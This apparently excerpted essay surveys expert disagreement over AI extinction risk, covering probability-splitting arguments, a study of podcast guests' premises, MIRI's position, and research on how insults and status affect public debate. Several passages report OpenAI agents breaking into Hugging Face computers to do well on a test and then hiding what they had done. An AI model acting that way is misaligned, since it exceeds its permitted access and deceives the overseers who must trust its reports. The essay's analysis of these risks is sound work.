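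Yudkowsky thinks Silver mistakenly imagined Trump at the later hurdles without fully accounting for how strong a candidate must be to clear the earlier ones. The reviewer's table may contain a similar mistake. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than many people hoped, yet the reviewer gives the better methods the same 70% chance of success. Lowering that chance to 40% would double the final answer to 5.2%.

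A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is treacherous. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three as if they were independent gives 12.5%. Because the steps tend to happen together, the chance of all three is actually 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or about 36.5%, nearly three times as high.

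Yudkowsky also objects that people tend to avoid extreme estimates, so adding steps lowers the final estimate even when some of the steps are almost certain. He adds that a list of steps can omit other routes to the same outcome. Harms notes that the reviewer's list leaves out misuse, to which the reviewer separately gave 8%, and the gradual loss of human influence.

These are good reasons to check a low estimate, but they don't show that it is wrong. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates on another subject Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that he had taken the earlier steps into account and that "fallacy" was too strong a word without more examples. A commenter on the post who had taken part in a large forecasting project said its top forecasters split questions into steps all the time.

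Splitting can also push an estimate up. In Harms's example, someone divides humanity's survival into 100 separate years, gives each a modest-sounding 99% chance of survival, and ends up with a 63% chance of doom. A worried expert can make the same mistake by listing many routes to extinction and adding up small, cautious-sounding chances for each. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* refers to this problem in its title. The four estimates invented for the sceptic could therefore be too low, but someone would have to argue that for each step.

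### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman's interviews often last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain their reasons. The researchers first published the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

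Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and broke it into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared their work and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, values and definitions, and added any that a speaker seemed to assume but didn't state.

The models found 209 conclusions about extinction and similar dangers, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. They then searched for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

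| Kind of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Koçak and colleagues conclude that the two sides disagree mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about what is good. They describe the main division as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something people design, and therefore as lacking the drives that evolution gave animals. Pessimists tend to think AI develops goals and abilities that no designer chose or foresaw. In the four-step argument, this is mostly a dispute about whether AI's goals will endanger people.

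The study's examples include LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, the safety researcher whose p(doom) is 99.99%. Besides gradual progress, LeCun expects advances to spread quickly through the industry, so no one gains a lasting advantage. He also expects everyone's AI assistant to block hostile AI, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that one failure could wipe out humanity.

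The example also shows a weakness of the method. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee safety forever. A person could believe both, just as someone can think the risks of flying are manageable while knowing that nobody can guarantee a plane won't crash. Part of their dispute is about how much safety is enough, which is closer to a question of values than the classification suggests.

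Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the students were reviewing the models' finished work, which is easier to approve than to produce independently. The main finding also depends on how the models classified each disagreement. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises and may have missed others.

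Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and Fridman's interest in technology probably steers them towards technical arguments. Still, the adversarial collaboration used a very different method and reached a broadly similar result.

### Theory, precedent and the burden of proof

People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what conclusions it justifies. Arepo counts instrumental convergence among the sweeping predictions that thinkers made before they had any data, and says such predictions have a very poor record. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration similarly distrusted long theoretical arguments.

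Some evidence does support the theory. Carlsmith wrote in 2022 that if advanced AI systems were going to deceive people, weaker systems would probably show crude forms of deception earlier. Gioino reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and that in many cases they tried to hide what they had done. A sceptic can reply that a program that loses its reward when caught cheating has a simple reason to hide it, and that this is very different from plotting against humanity. The incident supports one step in the theory, but the later steps remain untested.

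The two sides also cite different precedents. Worried experts point to the many species that humans have wiped out, while sceptics point to the many technologies that people learned to control. Both comparisons are imperfect, because earlier technologies didn't make plans, and the species that humans wiped out had not built humans, tested them and kept the ability to change them. Some precedents are compatible because they concern different questions. A person could accept AI's progress at Go as evidence of how fast AI might pass human ability, and also accept the drug industry as evidence about regulation.

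The burden of proof depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Criminal courts presume innocence because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person, while drug regulators require proof that a new pill is safe because they most want to avoid poisoning thousands of patients. Someone who applies the regulator's rule to AI will ask companies to prove that it is safe, and someone who applies the court's rule will ask the worried experts to prove that it is dangerous. They could both be right about the odds and still disagree about who has to prove what. Values may therefore play a part in the dispute, though Koçak and colleagues found it to be mostly about causes and forecasts.

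### How worried the worried are

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks humanity probably has less than a decade left. But he doesn't consider extinction inevitable. He wants countries to treat superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear weapons, and told the podcast host Nicholas Thompson that he could imagine supporting air strikes on data centres that had a real chance of building it.

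The book's claim is conditional on somebody building the system, so it is narrower than "we will all die". If one also assumes that society does little to stop the system, the claim still requires that its goals endanger people and that it is able to kill them. Each of these would need a probability of about 95% for the two together to reach 90%. Many people who take the risk seriously put both probabilities well below 95%.

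Experts disagree partly about how fast AI will pass human ability. A reader of the LessWrong version of *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) objected that MIRI's case relies on this happening extremely fast. If it took three years, the reader thought, it would be much harder to judge whether a takeover would succeed. People could use the time to study the systems, but the systems could also use it to gain influence.

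Kokotajlo expects misaligned AI to be in charge within a few years unless companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think it's likely that everyone will be dead by then. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. The philosophy blogger puts it at 2.6%, but calls it "totally fucking insane" that people accept such a risk.

They also disagree about the remedy. The blogger fears that near-certainty about extinction makes a ban look like the only thing worth trying, and thinks alignment research could help a great deal. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies that the institute wants both and hopes a ban will give the research time to catch up. He also thinks a non-expert who reads only the book shouldn't come away as pessimistic as its authors, because one short book on a disputed subject can't justify so much confidence.

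### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Progress over the past two years bears most on whether AI far beyond human ability will arrive. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger language models would stop failing at very simple sums. An OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for how liquids and gases flow. People who thought such abilities were many decades away should have raised their estimates. But mathematicians can check a proof, while many other jobs give slower and less certain feedback. Erdil predicts that AI will fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

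The evidence about AI's goals has been mixed. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents will break into other people's computers to do well on a test, but not that they value their own survival or want power for its own sake. Ordinary users mostly find current AI systems helpful and pleasant, and Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much this experience applies to systems far more powerful than people.

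The summer of 2026 was also a small test of the hope that a scare would make people act. OpenAI paused training and company leaders began to discuss limits, but by early December no ban on superintelligence had become law in the United States. A more serious accident might produce a stronger response, so the episode is only weak evidence for either side.

The evidence on whether AI could kill everyone has barely changed, and nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. Agents have become better at hacking, but the attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or other lasting harm.

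This helps to explain how a sceptic can watch AI solve famous problems and stay sceptical. If the sceptic in the example with invented numbers raised the chance of AI far beyond human ability from 30% to 95% and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of extinction would rise from 0.12% to 0.38%.

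## What personal attacks and status do to the discussion

Most people can't check for themselves whether a very capable AI system would seek power, or whether a company could contain one, so they have to decide which experts to believe. Participants in the debate try to influence that choice with personal attacks, and also by citing prizes, job titles and long lists of signatures.

### Insults, motives and diagnoses

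The personal attacks are mostly insults, accusations of self-interest, or claims that opponents belong to a cult or are mentally unwell. LeCun has used all of these against Amodei, calling him crazy, accusing him of hyping danger to stay in control, and linking him to a "messianic cult".

Insults rarely bear on whether AI is dangerous. Someone who calls an opponent crazy could mean that he has a record of bad judgement, but then the record is the evidence. For example, OpenAI's founders made poor forecasts in private, which is a good reason to doubt their deadlines, and calling them fools would not make that reason any stronger.

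An accusation of self-interest matters when listeners have only the speaker's word. The clearest example is a p(doom) given without supporting argument. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that an honest expert would warn the public 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. After hearing a warning from an honest expert, the listener should raise the estimate to about 31%. If there is an even chance that the expert has a financial reason to warn whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. If the expert would certainly have warned either way, it should stay at 10%.

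A speaker's motive can make a warning about AI worthless as evidence, but it can't turn the warning into evidence that AI is safe. Likewise, reassurance from someone who sells chips can be worthless as evidence without being a sign of danger.

Pointing out someone's motive doesn't refute an argument that other people can check. Jared Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, but anyone with suitable models can test his claim that reinforcement learning makes them more capable without improving their perplexity. Many of the claims in this dispute are harder to check because a company holds the evidence. For example, outsiders can't yet confirm what OpenAI reported about its agents' behaviour in May 2026, so the company's interests remain relevant until someone independent sees the records.

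Calling someone paranoid assumes the conclusion, since paranoia means fear without good reason. A worried expert who says that sceptics are in denial makes the same mistake. Accusing someone of belonging to a sect is more useful, because members of a close community may have copied each other's opinions. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. This is a reason to give effective altruists' opinions less weight than their number suggests. It applies equally to investors who talk mainly to other investors, and a group that shares an opinion may still be right.

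### How status stands in for reasons

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award but disagree about extinction risk, so the award doesn't show who is right. Yet Hinton's status made it news when he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk was not unreasonable. His status probably also made the figure more believable to many viewers, though nobody measured that effect.

The 2023 extinction statement probably helped persuade one participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's project to halve their estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This participant found the list of worried signatories reassuring because it suggested that society was responding.

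Lists might also persuade people by showing what others think. *Science by social media*, an experiment with blog comments about climate change, found that readers' attitudes depended partly on how much agreement they saw among other readers. Contrarian comments were associated with a 0.13-point drop, on a five-point scale, in acceptance that humans are warming the planet. The commenters were anonymous readers, so a list of eminent scientists could well have a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

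Experts defer to each other too. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups said that the most informative thing they could learn was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. That makes sense if those people have looked at new evidence. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a group can keep a mistaken estimate for years. The project recorded only what participants said they would do, so such a stalemate is plausible but not demonstrated.

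The popularity of the label "doomer" is well documented. Field wrote in 2025 that the online debate had begun to turn tribal, with names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". The reference list of *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) includes an Atlantic article called "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" and a TechCrunch one about "doomers" and "decels". LeCun has called Amodei a doomer, a word that is also applied to Yudkowsky, but of the two only Yudkowsky wants AI research halted. A reader who knows only the label will probably assume that the two men agree about much more than they do, though this is a guess.

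The press also seems to like a quarrel between famous rivals. Business Insider reported the October 2023 exchange under a headline about a "huge fight" between AI's "most famous leaders". In NC State's *Nuance or Conflict*, the communication researcher Andrew Binder suggests that reporters who cut nuance or highlight conflict could affect how the public sees a new technology, because many people trust scientists. To show that the press prefers such quarrels, someone would have to compare how much coverage went to, say, LeCun's attacks on Amodei and to the 11 points of agreement between the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams, and nobody seems to have done so.

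### Attacks on a scientist's money or skill

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared personal attacks with criticism of the research itself. They ran the same experiment on 439 American college students and 199 adults from an online panel. Participants read short scientific claims and rated them from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The claims were invented or obscure so that participants would not already have an opinion.

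In one example, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants read only this claim, while others also read one sentence of criticism, such as that the study had no control group or that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. The table gives the loss of support as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

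| What the extra sentence said | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist had a financial interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

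A financial interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the research. The gap between 0.58 and 0.39 among the adults was not statistically significant. Attacks on competence had no detectable effect.

The participants in Barnes and colleagues' study may have been reasonable. They had seen no data and had little except Martinez's word, and a payment from the manufacturer is a fair reason to discount it. The result is more worrying for disputes where people can judge the arguments themselves, because an accusation about money takes seconds to make and may do as much harm as finding a real mistake. If the result carries over to AI, Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators should persuade more people than an insult would. But the participants heard one unanswered sentence about a stranger, whereas Amodei can reply and many people already have an opinion of him.

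*Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* found a weaker effect. Readers of a health forum trusted a lobbyist about as much as a scientist. The researchers suspected that a single sentence mentioning the profession was too subtle. Barnes and colleagues also used a single sentence, but it described a specific payment, which may be harder to overlook than a job title.

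### Rude comments and hostile replies

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The “Nasty Effect”*, tested whether rudeness between strangers changes what onlookers think about a technology. A sample of 2,338 Americans, chosen to represent the population (UW-Madison, *Trolls win*, 2013), read a balanced newspaper blog post about tiny silver particles, which kill bacteria but may contaminate water. According to KPBS (2013), half saw polite comments beneath the post and half saw rude ones.

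Among people already wary of the technology, 46% called the risk high and 43% called it low after reading polite comments. After rude comments, 52% called it high and 32% low, according to Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations*. Rudeness lowered the perceived risk among supporters of the technology, according to the summary in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*. Rudeness therefore seems to have pushed people further towards the side they already favoured. But the share of wary readers who called the risk high rose by only six points, while the share who called it low fell by eleven, so some must have ended up with no clear view.

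*Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* (2020), a replication in Zurich with 162 people, found this effect for nuclear power but not for nanotechnology. The researchers split the participants between the two topics, so each sample was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. The mixed results make it hard to predict how rudeness would affect opinions about AI.

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) studied hostility from people who also gave arguments. In four experiments, 3,226 Americans read an invented online discussion about a vaccine or genetically modified food. One person spread misinformation, and in some versions a defender of the science replied. Either could be polite or hostile, which meant swearing, insulting the other person and writing in capitals.

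Tone had little effect on persuasion. In the first experiment, a hostile reply persuaded people slightly less than a polite one, with a d of about 0.2. In the third, which had 1,200 participants, a polite reply improved attitudes to the vaccine by 0.41 compared with no reply, and a hostile one by 0.32, but the difference between them was not significant. Hostile speakers did consistently seem less competent.

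This suggests that experts who lose their temper may damage their own reputation more than their argument, and that ignoring a false claim is worse than answering it rudely. However, Schmid and Werner chose subjects on which the science was settled and one speaker was right. LeCun and Hinton disagree about extinction, a question with no settled answer. If both are persuasive despite their tone, onlookers may hear two strong arguments and remain undecided.

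### When experts disagree in public

People's reaction to a disagreement depends on who is disagreeing. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed participants 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. The articles varied in whether the critic was an expert in the relevant field and whether the critic had a stake in the matter. The researchers repeated the experiment with 105 Australian students, 110 people of 22 nationalities recruited online, and 105 other Australians.

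All three groups trusted the original scientist less when the critic had relevant expertise. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' trust averaged 5.83 when the critic was a specialist and 6.54 when the critic worked in another field. The effect size (d) was 0.39 for the students and 0.26 and 0.27 for the other two groups.

The critic's stake had much less effect on trust in the original scientist. The effect was small among the students, and the researchers detected none in the other two groups. In the third experiment, participants also rated the critic, and they trusted a critic with a stake about one point less, but learning of the stake did not detectably restore their trust in the scientist under attack.

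If the same holds for AI, pointing out that LeCun's company is betting against language models could make people trust LeCun less without making them trust Hinton more. An exchange of accusations could plausibly lower trust in everyone involved. But the experiment had no version of the articles without a critic, so it can't show how much the disagreement itself reduces trust.

The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that trust tends to fall more when people see experts contradict each other than when all the experts say the matter is uncertain, though some of the other studies it covers point in the opposite direction. This tendency suggests that Hinton and LeCun might lose less public trust by explaining together what nobody knows than by each announcing that the other is wrong.

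Americans rate AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science is causing unintended consequences, according to *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which uses survey data from 2023 to 2025. The feuds may have contributed, but people could have reached the same view by using a chatbot or reading about job losses.

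### A calmer evening at Harvard

In March 2026 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

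Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Respondents answered AI Impacts' simplest question about extinction by choosing one of seven probability ranges, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which overstates the change. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 became more worried, and six became less worried.

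| Familiarity with the arguments | People | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people who knew less about the subject tended to be more worried. They may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have been easier to sway, and the survey results fit either explanation. Two of the experts (20%) became less worried.

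Of these experiments, only this one measured estimates of AI risk, and it shows that an hour of civil argument can change some people's minds. But the audience was self-selected, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Some people may have given higher estimates because they sensed that he wanted them to. The study also had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, or heard the same arguments with insults added.

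### Insults among ordinary users

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how hostile ordinary people are when they argue about AI. It used 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to support, oppose or debate AI, and four discuss it more generally.

A language model labelled each usable post as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. It labelled 30.0% of posts in the partisan communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The researchers checked these labels against human judgement on 766 posts. About a quarter of the posts labelled toxic were not, and the model missed about a fifth of those that were. These errors partly cancel out and are far too small to explain a nearly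 sevenfold difference.

Users in partisan communities mostly attacked people. In communities that support AI, 67.2% of toxic posts targeted its opponents, and in those that oppose it, 46.5% targeted its supporters. In the general communities, 67.5% targeted AI systems or the companies that make them.

The share of toxic posts in the partisan communities rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024 and has been fairly stable since. Big news brought more posts but did not make them much more toxic. When OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, posts rose by 141%, but the monthly toxicity rate stayed between about 28% and 32%.

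These are ordinary users, and many of them are arguing about art. Only one of the partisan communities, r/AIDangers, is named after AI's dangers, and it supplied about 2% of the posts the researchers labelled from those communities. The data end before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation. Nothing in the study suggests that these users learned to argue this way from LeCun or Musk.

### The California bill of 2024

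The split among scientists reached the California legislature in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut down any such model still under their control. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused serious harm.

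Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders to support the bill. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. In August, Li argued in Fortune that it would damage open-source development and university research. Bengio replied in the same magazine a week later, praising Li's scientific work before explaining why he disagreed.

The campaigns around them were less polite. Critics of the bill attacked Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it through its lobbying arm. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems and might gain business from compulsory audits. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the investors opposing the bill to show that their own motives were pure. Supporters of the bill pointed out that Li had founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital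 firm campaigning against the bill.

Both sets of facts were true and worth knowing, but how much they mattered depended on the claim. Li wrote that requiring an off switch would discourage people from building on open models. Anyone could check that against the bill's text, which by then applied the requirement only to models the developer still controlled. Her prediction that legal risk would make companies share less was harder to check, so readers had more reason to consider her judgement and interests. Hendrycks answered the accusation about his motives by selling his shares, but the sale didn't show that audits work.

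People could also easily find a motive for any position. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company. An admirer could call that sincere, and a critic could say he wanted to burden OpenAI.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model might be just as dangerous in a sensitive use. Lobbying may have influenced him, but there is no good evidence that the attacks on anyone's finances did.

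Newsom also asked Li and other experts to help the state work out better rules. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness from AI companies and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. This narrower law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the earlier bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Li's standing in the field presumably helped her get this role, but she also had relevant expertise. She had been a prominent critic of the earlier bill, and she helped shape a law that many of that bill's supporters could accept.

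### The case for arguing in the open

A public fight usually draws more attention than a careful report. Coxon's posts reached a far larger audience than the adversarial collaboration did, and some of those readers must have then read the arguments. Public fights also bring out facts that the participants would not have volunteered. Hendrycks sold his shares after his opponents made an issue of them, and Musk's lawsuit put years of OpenAI's private emails into the public record.

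Opponents are also motivated to find mistakes. LeCun backed away from the word "lying" in October 2023 because people challenged it, and in July 2026 a quarrel over open models led Amodei to say exactly which restrictions he wanted. Polite colleagues might have let both men stay vague. Schmid and Werner's result supports this view, since even an angry reply was better than none.

Personal attacks may do the most harm by keeping people out of the discussion. A researcher who expects to be called a doomer or a corporate shill may decide to say nothing. The experiments on insults and rudeness can't detect this, because they tested readers and not the experts who might have spoken. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) treats a damaged discussion as a danger in itself. It warns that if people raise too many alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, others may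 stop listening to good ones, and that the quality of the discussion may fall if the subject becomes politicised.

No study has measured how these particular feuds have affected public opinion, researchers' willingness to speak, or any law. The effect on public opinion would be fairly cheap to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the October 2023 exchange with the accusations left in, the same exchange with only the arguments, or an unrelated article. They could then ask participants to estimate the risk, rate their trust in each scientist, and explain what LeCun and Hinton disagreed about.
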